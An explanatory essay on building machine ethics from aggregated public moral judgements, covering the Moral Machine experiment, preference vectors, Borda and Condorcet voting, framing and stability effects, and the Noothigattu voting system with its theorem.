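# Combining public moral judgements into machine ethics, and how much each respondent should count

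## What does it mean to take a machine's ethics from the public?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. In one approach, a designer picks principles from moral theory and works out how a machine could follow them. In another, researchers ask many members of the public moral questions, combine their answers, and build a machine that acts on the result.

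The usual example is a self-driving car whose brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a version shown to visitors of a public website. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people say the car should swerve and 400 say it should stay on course. What should the car do?

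Going with the 600 is the obvious answer, and it may be a decent one for this question. But a real car will encounter some other mixture of ages and road positions, perhaps with a third way out, and nobody will have voted on that case. So the proposal needs a way to predict what people would say about cases they never saw, and a way to combine their views when there are more than two options.

The proposal to take ethics from the public also needs to specify what the thousand people are reporting. A moral judgement is a person's view of what ought to be done in a case, which can easily differ from what that person wants. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Software that learned from her driving would travel quickly, while software that learned from her answers about how she ought to drive would save energy. Either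 could arguably reflect her "true" view. The proposal concerns judgements, but the questions don't always separate them from wants. Awad and colleagues write that visitors clicked the outcome they found "preferable", which could mean the one they wanted or the one they judged right.

### From answers to scores

Most of this research relies on pairwise comparisons, in which respondents see two options and choose the morally better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing down the rule behind it. Pairwise comparisons only require them to recognise the better option. A ranking, which orders every option from best to worst, carries more information. Ranking three options gives the answers to three pairwise comparisons, and ranking ten gives forty-five.

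Nobody can answer enough of these questions to cover what a car might meet. Awad and colleagues note that combining a dozen considerations already produces millions of scenarios. The standard remedy is to describe each option by a list of features and to estimate, from a person's answers, how much weight that person gives to each feature. The resulting list of weights is a preference vector. To score an option, multiply each feature by its weight and add up:

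score(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the features of the option and β₁ to β_d are the person's weights. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 23 features for the brake-failure problem, so d is 23. One feature is whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, another is whether they are crossing legally, twenty are counts of each type of victim (man, pregnant woman, female doctor, dog and so on), and the last is the total number of victims.

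Four features are enough to show how two people can disagree about the opening case. Ana and Ben, who are both invented, think every death is equally bad, except that a child's is worse. Ben also thinks it is worse to kill pedestrians than passengers. Ana doesn't, but she thinks it is slightly less bad to kill people who are crossing against the signal.

| | Each death | Extra for a child | Extra for a pedestrian | Extra for crossing against the signal | Score if the car stays | Score if the car swerves |
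|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Ben | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −4.2 | −3.5 |

Ana's vector favours staying on course and Ben's favours swerving. The vectors are useful because they can also be used to judge any other crash with these four features.

People don't always answer consistently, so Noothigattu and colleagues add random noise to each score. The answer is more predictable when the two scores are further apart. In their model, Ana would choose to stay about 92 percent of the time, and Ben, whose scores are closer together, would choose to swerve about 76 percent of the time.

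The simple sum, with separate weights for children and for legality, can't represent the view that a child's life deserves extra protection only when the child is crossing legally. So whoever picks the features and the formula has already decided which moral views the machine can represent.

### The Borda count

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one collective judgement or decision rule. Majority voting is the natural choice when there are two options, but with three there are several natural choices, and they can produce different results from the same judgements.

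Suppose the car could also turn onto the pavement, where one bystander would die. The thousand people now rank all three options, and they fall into three camps:

| People | Best (2 points) | Middle (1 point) | Worst (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Stay | Pavement | Swerve |
| 350 | Swerve | Pavement | Stay |
| 250 | Pavement | Swerve | Stay |

If the option that the most people rank first wins, the car stays on course, even though 600 of the 1,000 people think that is the worst option.

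The Borda count, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. Each person gives an option one point for every option placed below it, so with m options the one in position k gets m − k points. The totals are:

- Stay: 400 × 2 = 800
- Swerve: 350 × 2 + 250 × 1 = 950
- Pavement: 250 × 2 + 400 × 1 + 350 × 1 = 1,250

The car turns onto the pavement, although only a quarter of the people put that first.

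An option's Borda score also equals the number of pairwise votes it collects across all its rivals. The pavement has 600 supporters against staying and 650 against swerving, which gives the same total of 1,250. Halpern and colleagues describe the effect as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. The rule tends to pick the compromise that few people strongly object to, and its critics complain that this helps bland options against distinctive ones. Borda scores also don't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Someone who ranks staying first, the pavement second and swerving last gives the pavement one point, whether they find it almost as good as staying or nearly as bad as swerving.

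Holding a majority vote on every pair of options doesn't always avoid the choice of rule, because there may be no option that beats all the others. Here there is one, and the pavement wins again, but the method can fail with as few as three voters, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. For example, one voter might rank the options stay, swerve, pavement; another swerve, pavement, stay; and a third pavement, stay, swerve. Two of the three prefer staying to swerving, two prefer swerving to the pavement, and two prefer the pavement to staying, so every option loses to another. The Borda count doesn't settle it either, since each option gets three points. Seth Baum mentions one way out, measuring how strongly each person holds each view, but that requires comparing strengths between people.

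Car crashes are vivid but rather unrepresentative examples. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used the Borda count for a more ordinary decision, which charity should get a shop's surplus food. The team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, and with its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and software estimated a preference vector for each person from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, the Borda count merges the rankings, and a human dispatcher sees the resulting list. The trade-off is between need and driving distance. No lives are at stake, but people still disagree about what is fair, and the dispatchers handle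 far more donations than a committee could discuss.

### Three meanings of aggregation

The word "aggregation" causes confusion in this literature because writers use it for three different operations. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) distinguish them in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

Value aggregation combines several moral considerations within a single view, so even one person needs some kind of aggregation rule. Ana does this when she adds up deaths, children and traffic signals. Baum and Slavkovik's example is a content moderation system deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it would protect the child's dignity but suppress a historical document. Leaving it up would preserve the historical record and public access but fail to protect the child's dignity. Counting the considerations in favour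 of each option keeps the photograph up, two to one, while letting any single objection veto an option rules out both.

Uncertainty aggregation combines moral views when a decision-maker is unsure which to accept. Suppose somebody is 60 percent confident in Ana's weights and 40 percent confident in Ben's. The expected score for staying is 0.6 × (−2.1) + 0.4 × (−4.2) = −2.94, which is higher than the −3.5 for swerving, so this person would have the car stay. The sum makes sense only if Ana's and Ben's numbers are on the same scale, which is a large assumption. The same method covers uncertainty about facts, such as whether the pedestrians might jump clear. Baum and Slavkovik's formula handles both kinds of uncertainty at once. For every combination of a possible situation and a moral view, it multiplies the option's value by the combination's probability, then adds up the results.

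Taking a machine's ethics from the public involves social aggregation, which means combining the views of different people. Baum and Slavkovik also call this choice aggregation.

The last two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic can be identical. If 60 people out of 100 share Ana's vector and 40 share Ben's, averaging their scores again gives −2.94 against −3.5. But for the uncertain person, 0.4 measures confidence in Ben's view, and a good argument against that view should push it towards zero. For the public, 0.4 is the share of people who hold the view. A good argument may change some of their minds, but whether those it doesn't persuade should still count in full is a question about fairness as well as about who is right. Baum and Slavkovik think that designers often choose social aggregation in the hope of avoiding the other two kinds, but that they still face the hard moral choices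 elsewhere.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a machine might learn its values from people is older than the voting methods for combining their judgements. Seth Baum traces it to two lines of thought. One is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The other is "bottom-up ethics", in which a machine picks up morality from the people around it, roughly as a child does. Both involve merging many people's views, but Baum found that writers in neither tradition had said much about how to do it.

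The tools for combining people's moral judgements come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues credit *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) with first connecting the theory's computational branch to machine ethics. That short position paper is about groups of people and machines that must make decisions together, and it doesn't propose polling the public. Greene and colleagues warn that combining preferences alone may produce outcomes that follow no ethical principle. They ask whether ethical principles could enter such a decision as the preferences of an extra "dummy" participant, or whether the principles need different treatment.

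A year later, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) came much closer to the present idea in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collecting human judgements about them, and training software on the result. The features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault for a car, or how urgently a patient needs the organ for a kidney exchange. Where people disagree, one option they list is "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote". They also suggested that a combined judgement might be morally better than any individual's, because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out among many people. However, combining judgements does not remove an error that most people share.

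The Moral Machine website supplied the data, about 40 million decisions from around the world. Awad and colleagues had a practical reason for asking the public. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. They tell policymakers only that they will need to explain any decision that goes against a strong public preference, and do not say that the public's preferences should decide the matter.

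Noothigattu and colleagues went further and used the data to automate the decision. In their procedure, people compare pairs of outcomes, and software learns a preference vector for each person. The designers combine these vectors into one collective model in advance, because there is no time to consult voters in an emergency. The car then applies the model to the options it faces, but only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter. Developers have since applied the same pattern to language models, training them on people's pairwise comparisons of possible replies. Halpern and colleagues argue that when those people really disagree, such training is itself a way of combining preferences.

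### What every such system has to settle

Seth Baum lists three decisions that every designer of such a system must make. The first is standing, or whose judgements count. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust. In the food rescue project, the families who eat the donated food took no part, and staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. The second is measurement, or how to find out what each person's judgements are, which is difficult in the case of the fast-driving environmentalist. The third is aggregation, or how to combine those judgements into one, which is the problem in the example of the thousand people and their three options.

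How much each person counts is a separate choice from how to aggregate the answers. A designer who has settled on the Borda count still has to decide whether to give every ranking the same weight. Most voting rules satisfy anonymity, the requirement that the result not depend on who gave which answer. Anonymity treats the respondents equally, but they may not be representative of the public. If young men answer a website's questions more often than anyone else, counting every answer equally gives young men extra influence. A population weight corrects for this by multiplying each answer so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. A more contentious option is a group weight, which gives a group more or less say than its numbers warrant, for instance because the decision affects its members most or because they know more about it. Some researchers have also looked at response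 time, because they think a quick answer may reveal a strong preference.

Baum argues that designers can't leave all these decisions to the public, because a vote on who votes and how would itself need voters and a procedure, and somebody has to supply them at the start. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when an electorate of men decided to give it to them.

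## What has the public been asked, and how far can the answers be trusted?

The best-known collection of public judgements about machines comes from the Moral Machine, the website behind the example of the car with failed brakes. It went online in June 2016, and Awad and colleagues call it a "serious game". A visitor sees two pictures of the same crash, one where the car stays on course and one where it swerves, and clicks on one to answer "What should the self-driving car do?" After thirteen dilemmas, the visitor gets a summary of which characters they spared and sacrificed most, which they can share with friends. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

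Each dilemma sets one group of up to five characters against another, and the dilemmas vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: human or pet, more or fewer, young or old, male or female, fit or overweight, and high or low in social status. Three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to save the group, whether the group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Software combines the factors at random so that researchers can separate their effects. If the children were always pedestrians, for instance, researchers couldn't tell whether visitors favoured children or pedestrians.

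To measure how much a factor mattered, Awad and colleagues subtracted one probability from another. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = P(visitor spares the group, if it is the younger one) − P(visitor spares the group, if it is the older one)

with the other factors averaged out. An effect of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean that visitors always spared the younger group. The result was 0.49. Since visitors had to spare exactly one of the two groups, the two probabilities add up to 1, so they must be about 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, visitors spared the younger group roughly three times out of four.

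The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were a little stronger, and these three were the strongest of all. Visitors had weaker preferences for pedestrians crossing legally, people of high status, fit people and women. The weakest preference was for staying on course over swerving, at 0.06, which amounts to a split of 53 to 47.

Visitors were slightly more willing to save a dog than a criminal, a result that Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, cited as an example of unethical public advice in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. The preference for the young is more serious, because it conflicts with the rules that a German ethics commission proposed for self-driving cars in 2017. Those rules put human life above animal life, as the visitors did, but they prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age.

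The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the designers include. In the age dilemmas, one group was always older than the other. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues estimate that if the two groups had been alike on the factor being tested in half of the dilemmas, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large, because a factor can't affect the choice when both groups share it. So 0.49 describes how much age mattered when the ages differed, not the percentage of people who hold some view about age.

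### Who answered, and whether it mattered

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used software to group countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster contains Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The "Southern" cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

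The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern visitors also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. The moderate preference for law-abiding pedestrians was about the same in every cluster. The clusters roughly match an existing map of world cultures, which is reassuring because clustering software will find groups in almost any data. Countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to give answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49.

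Other correlations are a bigger problem for treating the answers as moral guidance. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status (a correlation of 0.41). Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who live with inequality may absorb it into their moral views, but they don't try to prove causation.

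Respondents' backgrounds made surprisingly little difference within the sample. Nearly 493,000 visitors filled in an optional survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. Both men and women favoured sparing female characters, but men did so by 0.06 less. The preference for sparing humans over pets rose by 0.09 for each standard deviation of religiosity. No group reversed the direction of a preference.

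That finding is about the averages of large groups, and individuals can still disagree a great deal. About a quarter of the choices in the age dilemmas favoured the older group. If young and old visitors both split three to one, their averages will match even though many visitors of each age disagree with the majority.

The visitors were also unrepresentative of the world's population. About 70 percent were men, and most had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France were overrepresented. Awad and colleagues reply that these are roughly the tech-savvy people most likely to have opinions about self-driving cars and to buy them early. But the dilemmas also concern people who will never buy such a car and could be hit by one.

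The preference for sparing the young disadvantages old people, few of whom took part. Those who did also favoured the young, but seventy-year-olds who play a viral game about car crashes may not be typical of their age group. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that giving older participants more weight would correct their share of the sample but would not make them more typical.

Awad and colleagues ruled out several simpler problems. The direction of the preferences was the same whether visitors used a phone or a computer, whether an option appeared on the left or the right, and whether a dilemma came first or thirteenth in a session. Visitors who opened the written descriptions of the characters showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so misread pictures had probably weakened the measured preferences. These checks make it hard to dismiss the results as careless clicking,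 but they can't establish whether visitors were asked the right question.

### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine never let visitors say that the car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this omission produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They recruited 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of a survey. One version forced a choice, such as whether to program cars to kill men and save women or to kill women and save men. The other also let people choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

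When they had to choose, 87.7 percent of people chose to save women. When the third option was available, 97.9 percent took it.

If everyone who wanted equal treatment had picked at random when that option was missing, about half of the 97.9 percent would have chosen women. Even if all the remaining people had also chosen women, the total would have been only about 51 percent, but it was 87.7 percent. So most people who think the car should ignore sex still lean towards women when they aren't offered that answer. Fitting a preference vector to forced choices would turn that leaning into a moral weight that many of these people would reject.

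Bigman and Gray make the same point with a thought experiment. If a website forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might show a racial bias, but nobody should conclude that the public wants racist cars.

In a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording. They argued that the third option sounded nicer because only the first two said "kill", and that it could equally have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this complaint with a second study, in which the third option mentioned killing but told the car to ignore personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent). But Awad and colleagues pointed out that the new wording had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27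 percentage points on half of the questions. The majority switched on whether the car should favour law-abiding pedestrians, with 53.1 percent now saying it should.

The reply also argues that visitors could have ignored age by choosing on other grounds. This is true, but the measured effect of 0.49 limits how many did. Visitors who ignored age would have spared young and old equally often, giving an effect of 0. Even if everyone else always saved the younger group, at most about 51 percent could have ignored age. In Bigman and Gray's first study, about 80 percent said that cars should treat children and elderly people equally. The samples differed, so the numbers don't strictly contradict each other, but it seems likely that many people endorse equal treatment as a policy and depart from it when looking at a particular crash.

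Awad and colleagues also let visitors adjust a slider for each of the nine factors after finishing a session, with the middle meaning no preference. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was the middle for sex, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for sparing humans, more lives, the young or law-abiding pedestrians. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier answers only on social status, where visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but set the slider to no preference.

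The sliders, though, started at the site's estimate of each visitor's preference, based on the choices the visitor had just made, and people tend not to move far from a starting point. Awad and colleagues got a similar result when they used only the sliders that visitors had moved, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

People mostly agree, across methods, that cars should save more lives. Their views on whether cars should favour children, or people of high status, depend on how they are asked.

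How much individuals change their answers with the wording is harder to say. Most experiments on wording give each version to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this design can't accurately measure the size of the effects. If support for an option is 20 percentage points lower in one group, perhaps 20 percent of people would change their answer with the wording, or perhaps 30 percent would stop supporting the option and 10 percent would start.

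### People who answer a different question

Some respondents don't accept the dilemma. The Robot Ethics Survey, which researchers at the University of British Columbia ran online for several years, included a scenario in which a driverless train is about to kill five people but can turn onto a track where it will kill one. Participants answered yes, no or neutral to turning the train, and had to write a reason or endorse somebody else's.

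Only 37 percent said yes, compared with about 90 percent in a well-known study of the ordinary version, where a human is at the switch. The reasons participants gave suggest why the figures differ. Many wrote that the train should stop, or that engineers should have built it so that it could. Others blamed the people on the track for being there. Somebody who answers no or neutral because the train ought to brake hasn't expressed a view on whether to sacrifice one person for five.

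These were small groups of students and volunteers who could see earlier participants' reasons, so the percentages are weak evidence. The reasons are more useful. Wishful thinking also appeared when the bystander was human. In a version posed by a member of the same group, 36 of 73 participants endorsed a reason that assumed the switch would avoid the problem. The Moral Machine didn't ask for reasons, so it would have recorded any similar thinking by its visitors as support for one victim or the other.

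People's moral judgements about self-driving cars can also differ from what they would buy. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who all later worked on the Moral Machine, published a series of studies of nearly 2,000 people. According to Scientific American, participants thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first.

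Both answers may still be true, since people often know what they ought to do and want something else, like the environmentalist who drives fast. But the gap between them weakens one practical reason for consulting the public. Awad and colleagues worried that people would refuse to buy cars whose ethics they disagreed with. If the gap Bonnefon and his colleagues found is real, people may also refuse to buy cars whose ethics they approve of.

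### Asking the same people again

Several research teams have asked the same people the same moral questions more than once to see whether their answers stay the same. If the answers changed from week to week for no reason, it would be hard to say that a machine trained on them followed people's moral views.

The first such studies used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether somebody should cause one death to prevent several. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same participants six of these dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Between 8 and 20 percent switched sides, depending on the dilemma, and those who had switched once were more likely to switch again in a third round. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two questionnaires of moral statements were about as unstable, which suggests that the instability isn't specific to extreme dilemmas.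 It also found that the changes couldn't easily be explained by people changing their minds for a reason.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a question closer to what a real machine might face. Each of the ten sessions, held over two weeks, had sixty pairs of patients. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

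In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports one elderly dependant, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependants, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Over all sessions, 53 percent of the answers favoured A.

For each pair, Boerstler and colleagues worked out which patient a participant chose more often, and how often they chose that patient. On the easy pairs, people were more than 99 percent consistent. On the three hard pairs in the larger of the two studies, consistency averaged 86 to 88 percent. Only 5 of the 52 people in that analysis gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

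Those figures understate how often two surveys would disagree. If someone picks A with probability p each time, independently, the chance of getting two different answers on two occasions is:

P(different answers) = 2p(1 − p)

For p = 0.86 this is about 0.24, so a person who is 86 percent consistent would contradict themselves nearly a quarter of the time if asked the same question twice.

The evidence suggests that people's inconsistent answers weren't due to inattention. On the hard pairs, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their estimated scores for the two patients were closer together, as expected under the noisy scoring model of Noothigattu and colleagues.

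The model handles changes in the weights themselves less well. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed 83 percent of the time on average. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, 78 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting a model to so few answers, since an artificial respondent who followed fixed rules perfectly scored only 89 percent, but real people scored lower still. This problem affected the comparison between people less, because it used all of each person's sessions.

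Boerstler and colleagues had only 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, too few to say much about how individuals differ. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and they did so more often when a pair involved more trade-offs.

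The participants were unstable in different ways. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, keeping the ones they cared about most. Others kept using many features but changed how much each one mattered. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. In most of the tests, its predictions for this least stable group also got worse as the number of questions since training increased.

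Whether this should worry a designer depends on why people changed. Someone who stops considering the patient's obesity in the fourth session may have decided that counting it is unfair, or may just be tired and looking for a shortcut. The machine should follow the later answers if the person has learned something, and the earlier ones if they are tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and will have to ask people for their reasons.

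### What people say when they explain themselves

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public. They asked each participant to choose between two kidney patients in three separate pairs, and encouraged them to talk through their reasoning. Many said they weighed features and added up points, which is roughly how a preference vector works. But when they explained particular decisions, they often reasoned in ways that a weighted sum of features can't represent.

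Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before considering it. One cared whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Suppose this participant must choose between a patient with two children who would gain 10 years of life and a patient with one child who would gain 11. Both have children, so the second patient should get the kidney for the extra year. A simple scoring model has to give every extra child the same weight. If that weight is large because children matter a lot to this participant, the model will choose the first patient.

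For other participants, the importance of one feature depended on another. Two said that dependants mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. Designers can add terms to the formula for such cases, but they have to know which terms to add, and these differ from person to person.

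People who make the same choice for different reasons can disagree when the circumstances change. Some participants held heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because they thought the patient was to blame for the illness. If the patient has been sober for ten years, the first group may well change their minds and the second may not, but a survey that lists only past drinks per day would record the same negative weight for drinking in both groups.

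Some people were also still making up their minds. Four changed their view of a feature's relevance while discussing it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some wanted more information before committing. A website that offered only two options would have recorded their choices but not their doubts or changes of mind.

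Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and people don't always know why they choose as they do. But even one person who uses a threshold shows that a simple weighted sum can misrepresent a sensible moral view. The participants seemed aware of this difficulty. Thirteen thought AI could help with kidney decisions, and seventeen wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

### Which errors cancel out

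Proponents of combining judgements hope that individual mistakes will disappear in the crowd. Some of them do. It helps to separate the things that can push a survey's average away from the considered view of the public:

survey average = public's average view + sampling bias + shared distortion + average random slip

Sampling bias occurs when the people who answered differ from everybody else. Shared distortion occurs when the question skews everyone's answers, for instance by leaving out an option or making one sound nicer. A random slip is an answer that doesn't match the respondent's own view because they were tired, misread the picture or found the case too close to call.

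Only the last term shrinks as the sample grows. If individual slips are independent, average zero and have a typical size of σ, their average over n people has a typical size of σ/√n. That is a tenth of σ for a hundred people and a thousandth for a million. This is why the Moral Machine's estimates are so precise. The standard error of the age effect, which measures this kind of random variation, is only 0.0008. But Bigman and Gray changed the wording of one option and moved some of their results by 0.16 to 0.27. Forty million more responses would have reduced the standard error further, but would not have corrected for the effect of the wording or the shortage of old people.

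Random slips don't fully cancel out when the answers are yes or no, either. Suppose that 60 percent of people favour saving the younger group, and that everyone gives the opposite of their true answer 14 percent of the time. The survey will record 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57.2 percent in favour. This understates the majority, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. Since people slip more often on hard questions, the public will seem more evenly divided on them than it is.

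A survey can even report the wrong majority if one side answers less consistently than the other. Suppose 55 percent of people favour an option but contradict their own view a fifth of the time, while the 45 percent who oppose it do so only one time in twenty. Measured support would then be 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46 percent. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, but a survey that asks each person only once cannot detect it.

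Having many respondents also does little to make any one person's model more accurate. The Moral Machine had about 2.3 million respondents, who made roughly 17 decisions each on average. The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built on these data uses 23 weights per person. With fewer answers than weights, many sets of weights will fit a visitor's choices equally well, and choosing one requires assumptions or data from other visitors. That may be good enough for a system that merges everyone's views, but it is a poor basis for claiming to know what an individual visitor thinks.

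## How can many people's rankings be turned into one decision rule?

Noothigattu and colleagues built the best-known system for merging many people's views. They started with 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each, and fitted a preference vector to each person's answers. They then averaged these into a single vector, which can score the options in any crash almost instantly, and the system chooses the option with the highest score.

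The fitting step uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. In this model, the random noise in people's scores comes from a bell curve. The chance that a person with weights β chooses option X over option Z is:

P(X over Z) = Φ(β·X − β·Z)

Here β·X and β·Z are the two scores, and Φ converts the gap between them into a probability. Ben's gap of 0.7 gives the earlier figure of 76 percent, and Ana's gap of 1.4 gives 92 percent.

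Software has to infer the weights from the answers. For any candidate vector, the formula gives the probability of each answer the person gave, and the best fit is the vector for which the product of these probabilities is highest. For example, if a person answered two questions and one vector gives those answers probabilities of 0.92 and 0.76, the product is about 0.70. That vector fits better than one that gives each answer a probability of 0.6, for a product of 0.36. In this model the product has no local peaks below the highest one, so software can find the best fit quickly enough to repeat the job 1.3 million times.

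Averaging means adding the vectors and dividing by the number of people. For Ana and Ben, the result is −1 for each death, −0.5 extra for a child, −0.2 extra for a pedestrian and +0.15 for crossing against the signal. Staying on course then scores −3.15 and swerving scores −3.5, so the car stays on course.

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a vector that would reproduce the whole spread of the public's rankings, with each voter counting equally, but they had no straightforward way to compute one. They used the average vector instead, which they proved comes closest to reproducing the average of everyone's scores.

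### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on artificial voters whose true vectors they knew. They checked how often the fitted vectors of 20 voters gave the same Borda winner, out of five options, as the true vectors. With ten features, the winners matched 84.3 percent of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons and 92.4 percent when each made 100.

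Doubling the number of features to 20 cut the figure for 30 comparisons to 74.6 percent. The real visitors made fewer than half as many comparisons, which involved even more features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few comparisons for accurate individual vectors.

The averaging step did better. On artificial voters with known weight vectors, the average vector chose the same option as a Borda count of everyone's separate rankings up to 93.9 percent of the time. However, the test drew all the voters' weights at random around a common centre. An average should suit such a public best, because it has no opposing camps.

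On the Moral Machine data, the average vector agreed with the Borda count in 98.2 percent of 3,000 test dilemmas when there were two options, and in 95.1 percent when there were ten. These figures don't measure how often the system does what the public wants, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors themselves would have voted on the test dilemmas. Both methods used the same fitted vectors and differed only in whether the averaging came before the vote, so they could agree 98 percent of the time even if the vectors misrepresented the visitors.

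### Why the voting rule stops mattering

Once the designers have an average vector, they don't need to choose between voting rules. Noothigattu and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.1 for every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. A rule is neutral if exchanging the names of two options in every ranking exchanges them in the result, and monotonic if moving an option up in some people's rankings never hurts it. The Borda count has all three properties, and so does choosing the option with the most first places.

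The theorem assumes that all the rankings come from one list of scores plus Thurstone-Mosteller noise. The option with the highest score then wins or ties for first under every anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule.

The proof works by swapping two options. Suppose the pavement has a higher score than staying on course. Noise will still produce some rankings with staying above the pavement, but each is at most as common as its mirror image, the same ranking with the two options swapped. Now suppose a rule chooses staying and rejects the pavement. In each surplus ranking, meaning one that favours the pavement and has no mirror image to match it, raise staying to just below the pavement, then lower the pavement to where staying was. By monotonicity, neither move can make the pavement a winner. But the new set of rankings is the old set with the two names exchanged, so by neutrality the pavement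 must now win. This contradiction shows that no rule with these properties can choose staying and reject the pavement.

The theorem is sound, but its assumption rules out the disagreements that make voting rules differ. In the earlier example of three camps, the most-first-places rule chose staying and the Borda count chose the pavement. 400 people ranked the options stay, pavement, swerve, and nobody ranked them pavement, stay, swerve, so if everyone shared one list of scores, staying would have to score higher than the pavement. But 250 people ranked them pavement, swerve, stay, and nobody ranked them stay, swerve, pavement, so the pavement would also have to score higher. One shared list of scores could not have produced these rankings, however much noise we add.

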